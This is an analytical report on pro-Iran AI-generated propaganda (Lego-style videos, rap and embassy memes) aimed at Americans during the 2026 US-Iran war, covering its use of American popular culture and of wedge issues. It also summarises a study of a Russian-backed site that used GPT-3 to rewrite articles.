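# Iran's AI propaganda for American audiences in 2026 and its use of US popular culture

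## The Iran war and the AI videos of March to May 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within ten days, short animated films made with generative AI that took Iran's side were spreading on Western social media. The best-known films imitate Lego figures, though the Lego company had nothing to do with them. The films ridicule President Donald Trump, and over the following weeks they increasingly did so in English and through American culture, with rap, film parodies and jokes about quarrels inside Trump's movement. Iranian embassies and a military spokesman joined in under their own names.

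Wartime enemies of the United States had used pamphlets, cartoons and radio broadcasts to reach Americans during the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, but these were meant for soldiers in the field and rarely reached their families (404 Media, 2026). The Iranian material went straight to Americans' phones at home. In *Iran's propaganda machine trolls Trump*, a report for NPR, Kahn (2026) quoted Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, who said Americans are not used to being addressed by a country that their own military is bombing.

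The material came from studios, official accounts and unaffiliated creators. Studios made the polished films. The most famous studio is Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet also known as Explosive News or, in Persian, Akhbar Enfejari. It reportedly has fewer than ten employees (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It presents itself as independent, but RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, ties it to the Iranian state in *Explosive Media*. The official accounts of embassies, spokesmen and state media posted their own taunts and shared the studios' work. The unaffiliated creators included a growing number of copycats, according to RRM Canada, and the Pakistani outlet Nukta Media, which made its own Lego-style film before the April peace talks.

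### The first day of the war

The opening airstrikes on Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and many other senior officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and countries allied with Washington. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf on which much of the world's oil trade depends. Energy prices rose, which raised costs for people far from the war.

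On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Most of the dead were children, but the counts differ. Iran's figure is 168, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) gave as the number of people killed and Iran's embassy in The Hague, in a 12 March post that 404 Media reproduced, gave as the number of schoolchildren. A later tally lists 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 73 of them boys. The usual description in the films and much of the press, "girls' school", is therefore at best incomplete.

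Trump said that Iran had bombed the school itself. The evidence points to the United States, because the missile was apparently a Tomahawk and no other party to the war was using Tomahawks, according to The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls Trump’s Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda Video* (2026). An American investigation began in March, but its results were still unpublished by July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported. Almost everything Iran's side made that month relates to Minab in some way. The films contain a good deal of invention, but they are based on a real event for which the American president had offered a false explanation.

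### The first films

Explosive Media began posting one-minute Persian commentaries with human presenters to a small audience in June 2025. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, it switched to English and to Lego-style animation. RRM Canada found that accounts of the Russian state broadcaster RT and of Iranian state media were promoting the first of these animated videos on X within twelve hours.

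A two-minute film, "Narrative of Victory", appeared in the same few days, though news reports differ on the date. *Iran deploys Lego VIDEO in PR war against US* (torre.news, 2026) reported that it was already circulating widely online on Sunday 8 March. The Jerusalem Post dated it to Tuesday 10 March, when Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, shared it. The Daily Beast, citing The Times of London, reported that Iranian state media aired it that Tuesday. These dates are compatible if the film was online by 8 March and broadcast on state television on 10 March.

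It may also be the same video that Explosive Media posted on 7 March. In *Lego Propaganda*, an article for the exile news site IranWire, Tabriz (2026) wrote that the group started in the first week of the war with a film about the American and Israeli attack and Iran's retaliation. Tabriz gives its title as "Narrative of Conquest", and the Persian *revayat-e fath* can mean either "narrative of conquest" or "narrative of victory". The Jerusalem Post and AFP's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (2026) credit a different maker, a state-run institute also called Revayat-e Fath. The Post bases this on an apparent watermark, which could just as well be the film's title. One film with two reported makers seems more likely than two films with the same name and plot in the same week, but nobody has settled the question publicly.

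The film has no dialogue. A toy Trump sits between Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the devil, leafing through an album labeled "Jeffrey Epstein File". Trump flies into a rage and hits a red button, and a missile with an American flag on it heads for a classroom of girls in pink headscarves. The screen goes black. The film then shows a backpack and a pair of shoes in the rubble, and an Iranian officer weeping over them. The remaining scenes show revenge, with strikes across the region, gunboats closing the strait, stockbrokers in despair, and Netanyahu running down a tunnel full of rats. A closing caption dedicates the film to 178 dead students, ten more than Iran's own count.

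Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier and convicted sex offender who was once a friend of Trump's, died in a Manhattan jail in 2019. The "Epstein files" are the US government's investigative records on him. A law passed in late 2025 required the Justice Department to publish them, and Trump appears in them several times. The film's opening implies that Trump went to war to bury the files. The Daily Beast reported that Trump's critics at home were making the same accusation, which remains unproven. The scene also presents the Minab strike as a deliberate act of anger, whereas The Daily Beast described the missile as a stray.

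The Jerusalem Post compared the film's battle scenes with reported attacks. Iran had attacked every place outside Israel that the film shows under fire, including a British base in Cyprus, the Burj al-Arab hotel in Dubai and American bases in Bahrain and Iraq. Inside Israel, the film shows missiles demolishing a terminal at Ben-Gurion airport and hitting a building labelled as Netanyahu's office but drawn as the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. No one had reported hits on the terminal, the office or the Knesset.

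Much of this had been done before. In June 2025, during the twelve-day war in which Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian state media released a Lego-style film with the same trio of Trump, Netanyahu and the devil. According to The Jewish Press (2025), it ended with the line "We are the ones who control the game" in Hebrew, Persian, Arabic and English. An Israeli source, which The Jerusalem Post did not identify, published a similar video that month about Mossad agents at work inside Iran. In 2020, the Chinese short film "Once Upon a Virus" used Lego-style figures to mock the American response to Covid. In 2025, Russian propagandists spread pictures of fake Lego sets showing soldiers' funerals before an election in Moldova. 404 Media, which lists the Chinese and Russian cases, thought the speed and scale were new in 2026.

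### From wordless film to English jokes

The White House was already posting war memes. On 5 March its X account posted a video that combined war footage with clips of Superman, Optimus Prime and Walter White from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Another video alternated American football tackles with missile strikes. Kahn reported that Iran's output accelerated soon afterwards, and some commentators treat the American clips as the provocation. The clips may have set the tone, but they can't explain the Lego format, which Iran had used nine months earlier.

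In about three weeks in March, the videos went from pictures that anyone could follow to English lyrics and a punchline that depends on knowing how Trump writes. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026), the first film was followed by "Victory Chronicles Part 2", a three-minute video in which Iran and allies such as Yemen's Houthi movement seal the strait and overrun American and Israeli positions. "Trump's Last Gamble" came out within days. By the end of the month, the newest video had an AI-generated rap soundtrack and ended with "No Thanks You For Your Attention to This Matter", a garbled version of the phrase Trump likes to end social media posts with.

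Iranian officials did something similar. The embassy in The Hague posted a solemn memorial to the children of Minab on 12 March, but it also shared a parody of the Pixar film *Inside Out* in which demons inside Trump's head demand lies for the press. By the end of March the Revolutionary Guards' spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, had said in a flat voice, "Hey, Trump, you are fired", using the catchphrase from Trump's years as a reality television host. He also called Trump "the corrupted Island Man", after Epstein's private island. Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's National Security Council, had also used taunts about Epstein before an Israeli airstrike killed him in March.

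### Ceasefire and blockade

Through late March and early April, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the strait. On 7 April he went further, saying "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back". Hours later the two governments accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated, and both declared victory.

Explosive Media announced that Iran had won and Trump had surrendered, and Iran's embassy in South Africa posted a picture of the Iranian flag with the words "Say hello to the new world superpower" (McNeil, 2026, *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*). Trump had not surrendered. Iran's government maintained that it had forced Washington to accept its ten-point plan, which included an end to all sanctions, but Trump had only called the plan a workable basis for negotiation.

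Negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 April and parted the next day without a deal. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April but kept the blockade, so the two sides remained in conflict for the rest of the spring, though the big exchanges of fire had mostly stopped. The jokes continued online. On 13 April Trump posted an AI image of himself as a Christ-like healer, then deleted it after complaints, some from his own Christian supporters. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* covers this episode in detail. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan turned the image into a video in which Jesus punches Trump and drops him into hell.

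YouTube also closed Explosive Media's channel in April for violent content. American aircraft struck Iran again on 7 May, after Iranian attacks on US warships. On 25 May, The New York Times published a guest essay proposing ways to answer the propaganda. The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June to formalise the process of ending the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

### "Slopaganda"

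"Slopaganda", the usual word for this material, is older than the war. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, combined "slop", the slang term for unwanted AI output, with "propaganda", and defined the result as "unwanted AI-generated content that is spread in order to manipulate beliefs" for political ends. Heaton (2026), in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, pointed out when Oxford University Press chose the word on 1 December that it had existed in the 1920s, for anything shoddy or thoughtless. The three researchers thought they had invented it, and they do seem to have been the first to use it for AI content. Oxford dates that sense to the end of 2025, apparently going by the journal version, but the paper was in circulation by March 2025.

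In their account, slopaganda need not be false, because propaganda can work by directing attention to true things. They reserve "disinformation" for content designed to deceive. They thought AI would add volume, speed and variety at low cost, and would make it possible to tailor a message to a small group or even one person, whereas a newspaper looks the same to every reader.

The Iranian videos match only part of that. They were produced quickly. A member of Explosive Media said the team could make a two-minute film in under 24 hours, and Tabriz counted at least two new ones a week. But there is no sign that Explosive Media tailored its films to individual viewers. It posted them openly, on one platform after another. "Unwanted" and the "low-quality" in Oxford's definition are also odd descriptions of films that people shared because they enjoyed them. This report uses the word for propaganda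 made from cheap, mass-produced AI content, whether or not the audience likes it.

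## How the content used American popular culture, and what AI contributed

Cultural fluency means using an audience's references, slang and running jokes correctly and at the right moment. The makers of the Iranian material did this by borrowing films, toys and phrases that Americans already knew, and by picking up jokes that Americans were already telling about their own politics. They also chose formats that people watch for fun and published while the subject was still in the news.

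Some of the references were very specific. McNeil noted allusions to the bruising on the back of Trump's right hand, which had set off speculation about his health, and to the contentious confirmation hearing of Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. A foreigner wouldn't learn about either from Hollywood, so whoever included them was following American news or had help from someone who was.

### The jokes

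In one Lego-style video, Trump fires missiles at Iran's power grid, sweats through a nightmare and ends up rocking on the floor in tears, eating a taco, with a white flag behind him and ceasefire papers at his feet. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's center on foreign influence operations, described the video in her New York Times essay of 25 May, which DT Next reprinted. The taco refers to TACO, short for "Trump always chickens out", a phrase that the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong coined in May 2025 for Trump's habit of announcing tariffs and then backing down. Viewers need to know the acronym to get the joke. The makers applied an American joke about trade to a war, just after Trump had threatened a whole civilization and accepted a truce within hours.

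Brandt's *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* also describes a video with a simpler gag. A sweating plastic Trump has asked for a ceasefire, and Iran is ignoring him. He holds up a sign that reads "VICTORY!" Then the camera moves to show that his trousers are on fire and the sign really reads "I am a loser". The burning trousers come from the playground rhyme "Liar, liar, pants on fire", and "loser" is one of Trump's favorite insults. Explosive Media built a rap around that word, with the letters L.O.S.E.R. rising from smoking ash, according to RTÉ's *Slopaganda - how Iran's viral videos skewer the US* (2026).

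The most elaborate borrowing from a film is a clip that Iran's embassy in Tajikistan shared on 14 April. It casts Epstein as Venom, an alien parasite from Marvel comics and films. Venom bonds with a human host, argues with him from over his shoulder and sometimes takes control of his body. In the clip, Epstein's head appears over Trump's shoulder and tells him, "Don't fight it, Donny. We've been bonded since the '90s." Epstein then takes control of Trump and promises "everything" to Netanyahu, who in this story holds compromising tapes. There is no evidence for the blackmail. Unlike the taco, the Marvel reference supplies the plot. A viewer who has seen *Venom* already knows that the parasite can control its host, so the clip can present a conspiracy theory as a familiar story.

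The *Pirates of the Caribbean* video has a much looser connection to its source. To Vima's *How Iran Is Gaining Ground in the Information War*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the video's Trump as a Lego-style buccaneer whose forces struggle to open the Strait of Hormuz and blockade Iranian ports until their ships sink. Pirates suit a story about stopping ships at sea, but the joke would work without the film. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, Sikora and Bodnar's (2026) study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also lists *Pirates of the Caribbean* among the references in Iranian diplomats' posts, along with Spider-Man, *Tom and Jerry* and *Forrest Gump*. *Forrest Gump* also appears in both of Brandt's pieces. None of these texts explains the Gump joke, so it shows only that officials used American films, not how well they used them.

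Other embassies did much the same with children's films. The embassy in Moscow posted Trump as a Minion, one of the small yellow creatures from the *Despicable Me* films, trying to open the strait. The embassy in The Hague shared a version of *Toy Story* in which Netanyahu is a boy playing with a Trump doll. "You are my favorite toy," he says. "You do everything I say." The Wall Street Journal called this a modern spin on an antisemitic trope.

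Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe joked without drawing on any film. When Trump told Iran to open the strait, in a post full of swearing, the embassy replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa added that the key was under the flowerpot, for friends only, and the embassy in Bulgaria wrote, "Epstein's friends need keys." The first reply works by taking "open" literally and treating the strait as a locked door. Only the Bulgarian reply requires any knowledge of America. The exchange follows the familiar format of a reply thread on X, where strangers compete to top each other's jokes. The Zimbabwe embassy used the format again when Trump set an 8 p.m. deadline for destroying Iranian civilization, asking whether early afternoon might suit him better.

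On 13 April, Iran's embassy in Thailand posted, "A wise man once said, 'Open the strait or I will covfefe'." "Covfefe" is a typo from a 2017 Trump tweet that Americans have joked about ever since. The post ended with Trump's usual sign-off, "Thank you for your attention to this matter", this time correctly worded.

Speed mattered because many of these jokes go stale within days. In mid-April Hegseth recited a prayer on stage that came from Quentin Tarantino's *Pulp Fiction*, in which a hit man delivers a largely invented Bible verse before shooting people. A Lego-style video about it was out a day later, according to Eurovision News Spotlight (2026), a fact-checking project of European public broadcasters. The film reference came from Hegseth himself, just as "covfefe" and the picture of Trump as a Christ-like healer came from Trump. Trolling in general "is the language in which Trump speaks,"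 according to Whitney Phillips, who teaches media ethics at the University of Oregon, and other leaders are now using it to answer him (quoted in EnterpriseAM).

### Why Lego, and what stayed Iranian

In the BBC's *We spoke to the man making viral Lego-style AI videos for Iran*, a representative of Explosive Media who calls himself Mr Explosive said the videos use toy figures because Lego "is a world language". Audiences also know the look from *The Lego Movie* and *The Lego Batman Movie*, and so expect fast jokes from Lego characters. The bricks are as well known in Iran as elsewhere, and Claus Valling Pedersen, who researches Iranian culture at the University of Copenhagen, told Danish radio and television that their innocence suits a story of good against evil. The figures may also have been convenient, since a video generator can probably keep a blocky plastic face consistent more easily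 than a human one.

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, whom Tabriz quotes, thinks the familiar look of the toy figures lowers viewers' guard just as the political message arrives. The political scientist Daniel Butler argues that toy figures also make war less graphic and therefore easier to share. A toy version of a scene with dead children can appear in a feed alongside recipes and football clips, whereas real footage would be hard to watch and platforms might remove it.

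The films also used Iranian and Shia imagery. In one, an Iranian man grills four American aircraft over a fire like kebabs. Several feature Husayn ibn Ali, the grandson of the Prophet Muhammad, whose death in battle in 680 is the central martyrdom of Shia Islam. Mr Explosive kept a green-feathered helmet associated with Husayn on the desk during the BBC interview. The makers evidently accepted that most American viewers would take Husayn for a generic warrior. His presence gives Iranian and other Shia viewers a figure from their own tradition in films whose jokes are mostly for Americans.

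### The White House's own clips

The White House's 5 March war video, "Justice the American Way", drew on *Braveheart*, *Top Gun*, Superman and *Breaking Bad*. A second administration video, since deleted, mixed missile strikes on Iran with footage from the shooting game *Call of Duty*. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, posted the cheat code for unlimited ammunition in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* above footage of air strikes, according to 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026).

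Some of these references suited their purpose poorly. Walter White, one of the heroes in the 5 March video, is a drug lord. *Tropic Thunder*, which the White House also used, is a comedy about pampered actors who play soldiers. Its director and star, Ben Stiller, demanded that the White House take the clip down, writing, "War is not a movie." *How Iran Won the Meme Wars* (Heer, 2026) reports that Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, speaking on *60 Minutes*, called it "sickening" to splice films with the bombing of people for entertainment.

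Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told RTÉ that the White House's clips were for Trump's existing supporters and worked on them, much like a continuation of an election campaign. Linvill said Iran was fighting "a global war" for opinion because it could not win the military one. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy told 404 Media that both sides wanted to reach Americans who watch short videos, including soldiers. Atherton said Iran wanted these viewers to give up on the war, while the White House wanted them to feel righteous about it. Atherton compared the American clips to "group-chat in-jokes aimed at keeping cohesion".

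Iran's advantage lay more in who could enjoy its jokes than in how recognizable its references were. 404 Media argues that almost everyone recognizes Lego, while video-game memes require familiarity with particular games. That is true of Lego, but a taco or "covfefe" takes more inside knowledge to understand than Superman does. A *Call of Duty* clip about a bombing raid has little appeal for an American who opposes the war, whereas a joke about Trump backing down can amuse his Democratic opponents, supporters who feel let down and most foreigners. 404 Media and Heer are both openly hostile to Trump, and their judgment that the White House clips failed assumes that the clips were meant to win over people like them.

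Neither the United States nor Israel tried anything similar on Iranians. McNeil mentions an early video in which AI made Netanyahu appear to speak Persian while urging Iranians to overthrow their government, but it contained no jokes. Iran's internet restrictions would have kept most such material from ordinary people anyway.

### How the films were made

Most of what the public knows about how Explosive Media works comes from interviews with its members. One member told The New Yorker that the team's members are between 19 and 25 years old. The group has also called itself "student-led", and the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting criticized The New Yorker for repeating that description too readily. No outsider appears to have met the whole team, so information about its size and its members' ages comes only from the group itself.

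A film starts with an event and a script. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good*, the creators talk about pacing and editorial choices like experienced digital producers. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* calls the stories "tightly-scripted". These descriptions fit the finished films, in which scenes follow the lyrics line by line, but they don't show whether people or a language model write the English.

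Creators of such films usually draw each scene with an image generator, turn each still into a clip a few seconds long with a video generator, and join the clips in an editing program. Explosive Media probably works in a similar way, but at the end of March 404 Media did not know which tools were behind the Iranian videos. The firmest evidence about tools concerns a different creator. Eurovision News Spotlight found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI products put into what they generate, throughout the video of Epstein possessing Trump, so at least part of that video came from Google's tools. But the video carried the logo of TheForbiddenClothes, an account that posts AI memes and sells merchandise with the same artwork, and the embassy had only shared it. Tabriz also names Google's video generator Veo 3, but as a tool behind fake combat footage from the June 2025 war.

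The soundtrack, usually rap, is also AI-generated. The group opened accounts on Spotify and SoundCloud, and in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN at the end of November, Mr Explosive listed music sales and licensing among its sources of income, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026).

The work also requires a good internet connection, which most Iranians lacked during the wartime blackout. Mr Explosive told the BBC that the team used "journalist internet", which the government grants.

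The *Pulp Fiction* video came out a day after Hegseth spoke, and nobody could have prepared it before then. The group's claim that it can make a two-minute film within a day is therefore at least plausible for a film of some length. The group's total output is less clear. Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) counted about ten videos as of 11 May, but Tabriz's figure of at least two a week implies about eighteen between 7 March and that date. One of the two may have counted only the bigger productions.

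Speed can also come from preparation. The BBC reported that one video about the ceasefire agreement appeared before any official announcement. The group may have had a tip, or it may have guessed, since a truce was already being discussed and a video declaring victory would have suited almost any terms. Either way, AI saved labor. Linvill told RTÉ that content like this would have taken at least weeks to produce a few years earlier. At that pace, a joke about Hegseth's prayer would have come out in May, when few people remembered the prayer.

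### Whether AI supplied the idiom

AI explains the speed and the polish, but people dispute whether it also explains the jokes. Emma Briant, an expert on information warfare at the University of Notre Dame, thinks it largely does. Countries like Iran used to lack the expertise to talk to Western audiences, she told RTÉ, and AI trained on Western data has changed that because it is "fine-tuned for Western humour and cultural references". A language model trained on a vast number of American posts and song lyrics can turn an instruction in Persian into rhyming English insults, and an image generator can already draw Venom. A small team in Tehran therefore no longer needs a rapper, an animator or a native speaker.

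AI is not a full explanation, because others have the same tools. China has excellent AI, yet Brandt calls it "surprisingly bad at the online propaganda game". Brandt worries that Beijing could use AI to fix this, so Briant may be right about what the tools make possible, but they evidently don't produce effective propaganda by themselves.

Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS instead credits Iranian institutions, telling McNeil that the meme war "comes from institutions that are very aware what the American public is ...". Analysts McNeil consulted trace that awareness to a decades-old program of promoting narratives against the United States and Israel. This explanation has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't explain why Iran's propaganda was so dull for most of that time if Iran had been studying Americans for decades.

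According to Narges Bajoghli, an anthropologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies Iranian media, the older producers came out of the 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq in the 1980s. In a New York magazine article that Heer quotes, she calls their films of martyrdom "heavy" and "elegiac." The films moved people who already shared their symbols but reached nobody else. About ten years ago, the Revolutionary Guards saw the problem and began investing in production companies that could appeal to a younger, more global audience. Some of the old guard resisted. Then the war began, the strikes killed many of the older leaders, and the younger producers got what Bajoghli described to the Wall Street Journal as a full green light.

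After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, 404 Media recalls, the cleric Shahab Moradi complained on Iranian television that America had no heroes of comparable standing to strike back at. "Are we supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob?" he asked. Moradi saw the characters only as proof of American emptiness, but six years later Iranian diplomats were posting Spider-Man jokes.

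Bajoghli's account fits the change at the embassies, which before the war posted mostly about things like trade delegations and agricultural programs. The diplomats presumably knew American humor before March and started using it because someone allowed it or because the war gave them a reason. The account fits the films less well. State media released a Lego-style film in June 2025, when the old leadership was still alive, and Ali Khamenei said in 2024 that media was more effective than missiles at making an enemy retreat, so at least some of the old guard favored the effort. But the June film had none of the American in-jokes that the younger producers in Bajoghli's account are supposed to have added.

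The embassy quips are the best available test of what AI was needed for. Millions of people saw "We've lost the keys", a four-word text post with no animation or soundtrack. An embassy employee could have asked a chatbot for a witty reply, but there's no sign of that, and the follow-ups about flowerpots read like colleagues showing off to each other. The "covfefe" post from the embassy in Thailand reproduced Trump's sign-off exactly, whereas Explosive Media, which used AI to make its films, had ended one two weeks earlier with "No Thanks You For Your Attention to This Matter". A language model would rarely make that mistake, so it looks like the work of a person writing in a second language. One slip doesn't prove much, but it suggests that people in Tehran were writing at least some of the English themselves.

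Explosive Media's history doesn't show how much AI contributed to its growth. RRM Canada found that the group's small audience grew quickly once it switched to AI videos. But the group also changed its language and format that same day, a week into a war that people around the world were following.

### Borrowed fluency

A good part of the content's fluency in American popular culture didn't come from Iran. The embassy in Thailand posted an image resembling a "Trump 2028" campaign logo, altered to read "Trump $20.28 per gallon". The image had been circulating on American social media since March. A German comedian made the "Blockade" song, and the Venom clip came from the merchandise seller. In each case the embassy noticed something that was already popular and put the Iranian flag next to it. That required taste and a feed full of American jokes, but no AI on the embassy's part, even if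 the original creator used a lot of it.

Some of the people making pro-Iran content also lived in the United States. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), following a report in the New York Post, identified Mahdi Hemmat, a 37-year-old nurse in Milwaukee, as the maker of a series of Lego-style videos praising Iran. Hemmat had already told RT in April that he made them. Nothing in the article connects him to Explosive Media, although the headline suggests he made the famous films. According to The Irish Times' *Iran has unleashed Gen Z tech warriors to ridicule the Trump administration* (2026), IranWire claims that an old political ally of Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, lives in the United States and is behind Ghalibaf's much-shared English posts. If that is right, it would explain why his account,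 one of the wittiest official ones, sounds American.

404 Media also points to a commercial source of know-how. Social media companies pay creators more for American viewers than for most others, so for several years people in poorer countries have made a living from AI slop aimed at Americans. Some of them sell courses on what Americans like. A propagandist in Tehran could have learned from plenty of free examples, regardless of what the state's own institutes knew.

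Mahsa Aminolahi, an Iranian journalist who grew up in the country, doubts that the content was tailored much. "It's just the packaging that has changed a little bit," she told Eurovision News Spotlight, because the message is the one Iranians have heard since 1979. One widely shared video supports her view. In under a minute, it shows a Native American, a boy in Hiroshima, a schoolgirl from Minab and other victims of American power, all looking up at the sky. *Everything is Shock and Awesome* (Bajoghli, 2026) cites the same video as an example of appealing to views that people already hold. The two readings are compatible, because Iranian propaganda has long listed American crimes, and by 2026 many people in the West had a similar list of their own, particularly after the war in Gaza.

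### What happened when a Russian-backed site adopted AI

No one has measured what AI did for Iran's propaganda, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured what it did for a Russian operation. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Its purpose was to plant false stories, mostly about Ukraine, among many ordinary articles that made the site look real. Until September 2023, its operators copied the ordinary articles word for word from other sites, chiefly RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because notes GPT-3 generated for the operators kept appearing in the published text.

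Researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the periods before and after DC Weekly switched to AI. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. The researchers used the busier earlier months as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the last two months before the switch, and comparing with those would have exaggerated AI's effect.

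Individual articles also came to mix more topics. Wack and colleagues estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p, which is zero when an article sticks to one topic and rises as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost double, though it is an increase of about 55 percent. This measure doesn't show whether the site as a whole covered more topics. A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned a subject. Between June and October, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not account for the increase.

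For the survey, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, keeping 880 people in the analysis. Readers rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

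AI let DC Weekly's operators produce much more material that was about as persuasive as before, though the researchers caution that something else may have changed at the site at the same time. DC Weekly also published text and misrepresented what it was, while Explosive Media's Lego-style films are openly partisan and depend on humor, which nobody tested. The finding on quantity probably applies to Iran, because AI replaced slow manual work there too.

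The leaked notes offer more clues about where the idiom came from. The operators told the model what attitude to take, for instance to be cynical about the American government and to favor Republicans. They also had it score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use, so AI can do some of the work of finding good subjects. But the American material came largely from Fox News. GPT-3 rewrote what American journalists had already written for Americans, much as Iran's embassies posted jokes Americans had already made.

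## The American divisions the content worked on

In the spring of 2026, the pro-Iran content took up disputes Americans were already having over the Epstein files, Trump's health, the alliance with Israel, race, and religion. These were wedge issues, existing disputes within a society that an outsider can use to set its members against each other.

Iran did not start any of these divisions. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Tabriz cites, describes the approach as exploiting grievances that Americans already had. Linvill also told The Globe and Mail that he thinks the jokes satisfy an appetite Trump's Western critics already had for seeing him mocked, according to Morrow in *Iran continues to mock Trump with AI*. The analyst Alex Goldenberg, whom Tabriz also cites, goes further and says that Iran looks for "fault lines" in American debate and widens them. Supporting that claim would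 take evidence that the videos made the disputes grow, which is much harder to get than evidence that Americans were already having them.

Some of the wartime content was fabricated, such as a video of a missile hitting Liberty Island in New York Harbor, which Myers, Hsu and Thompson mention in their New York Times report *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*. Unlike most of the Lego-style videos and embassy posts, that video did not draw on an argument among Americans.

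McNeil's Associated Press report of 9 April, which PBS ran as *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*, covered most of these themes early on. The memes it describes showed Trump as old, out of step and isolated abroad, and mocked infighting in his movement. In one Lego-style video, an Iranian commander raps, "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne," while Trump falls into a bullseye made of Epstein files. Neil Lavie-Driver, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told McNeil that Iran wanted to stir up enough discontent with the war to make the West give in, which suggests that setting Americans against each other was mainly a way to stop the bombing.

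### The Epstein files

In the New York magazine article that Heer quotes, Narges Bajoghli wrote that Epstein "runs through nearly everything". Many of Trump's supporters had expected him to expose Epstein's powerful friends. Instead, lawmakers had to force him to sign the law that released the files, according to We Got This Covered's *Iran just used Lego to go after Donald Trump, and it's jaw-dropping*. Critics called the war a distraction from the scandal, and said the same of the troops he had sent into Venezuela in January. Iran repeated the accusation about the war, which Bajoghli found circulating among leftists, liberals and, increasingly, Trump's own disappointed supporters.

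The content used the Epstein scandal in many ways. In one video Brandt describes, Trump tumbles through a whirlwind of documents while a voice sings that "the secrets are leaking, the pressure is rising". An Iranian embassy posted a picture of the astronauts of Artemis II, the American flight around the moon, burying a box of Epstein files on the lunar surface, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian Embassy posts AI video of Jesus violently punching and bloodying Trump* (2026). Explosive Media calls the American government "the Epstein regime" in its lyrics, and other videos portray an "Epstein class" that runs the country and worships Satan.

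That last idea resembles QAnon, the American conspiracy theory that a ring of devil-worshipping child abusers controls the government and Trump is secretly fighting it. The Iranian version makes Trump a member of the ring. It suits people who once believed some of QAnon and now feel cheated, as well as people who just dislike rich men who escape punishment.

An analyst quoted by 404 Media was struck by how often the videos connect Epstein's victims with the children killed in Minab. In a clip that Bajoghli describes, blonde girls carrying Epstein folders march beside Iranian schoolgirls toward Trump and Netanyahu, who are covered in blood and fall from a cliff into a river of fire. A video about Pete Hegseth promises "revenge for every American soul" that Trump's circle has oppressed. It uses allegations of sexual assault and heavy drinking, which Hegseth denies, that came up around his confirmation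 as defense secretary, and adds a baseless charge of Baal worship. Scenes like these let an American viewer side with Iran against Trump without feeling disloyal to other Americans.

Little evidence supports the claim that Trump went to war to distract from the Epstein files. His old friendship with Epstein and his appearances in the files don't explain why he went to war. The conflict also predates the law on the files, since Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Distraction could still have been one motive among several, and probably only testimony from people involved in the decision could rule it out. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, the White House said the Iranian propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality".

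The blackmail claim has even less support. On 16 April, Iran's embassy in Bulgaria shared a video by an artist who posts as Mujtaba Arts, in which Netanyahu holds the Epstein files and makes Trump dance on command. Trump says, "I cannot do this anymore," then wades through red liquid in a "Graveyard of Americans in Iran". The Venom clip, which features incriminating tapes, has a similar plot. Eurovision News Spotlight found no evidence for the claims in either video.

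The two claims also don't fit together very well. In the first, Trump starts a war to protect himself, and in the second, Netanyahu forces him into it. The videos alternate between them, so a viewer who finds the first plausible soon sees the second in the same feed.

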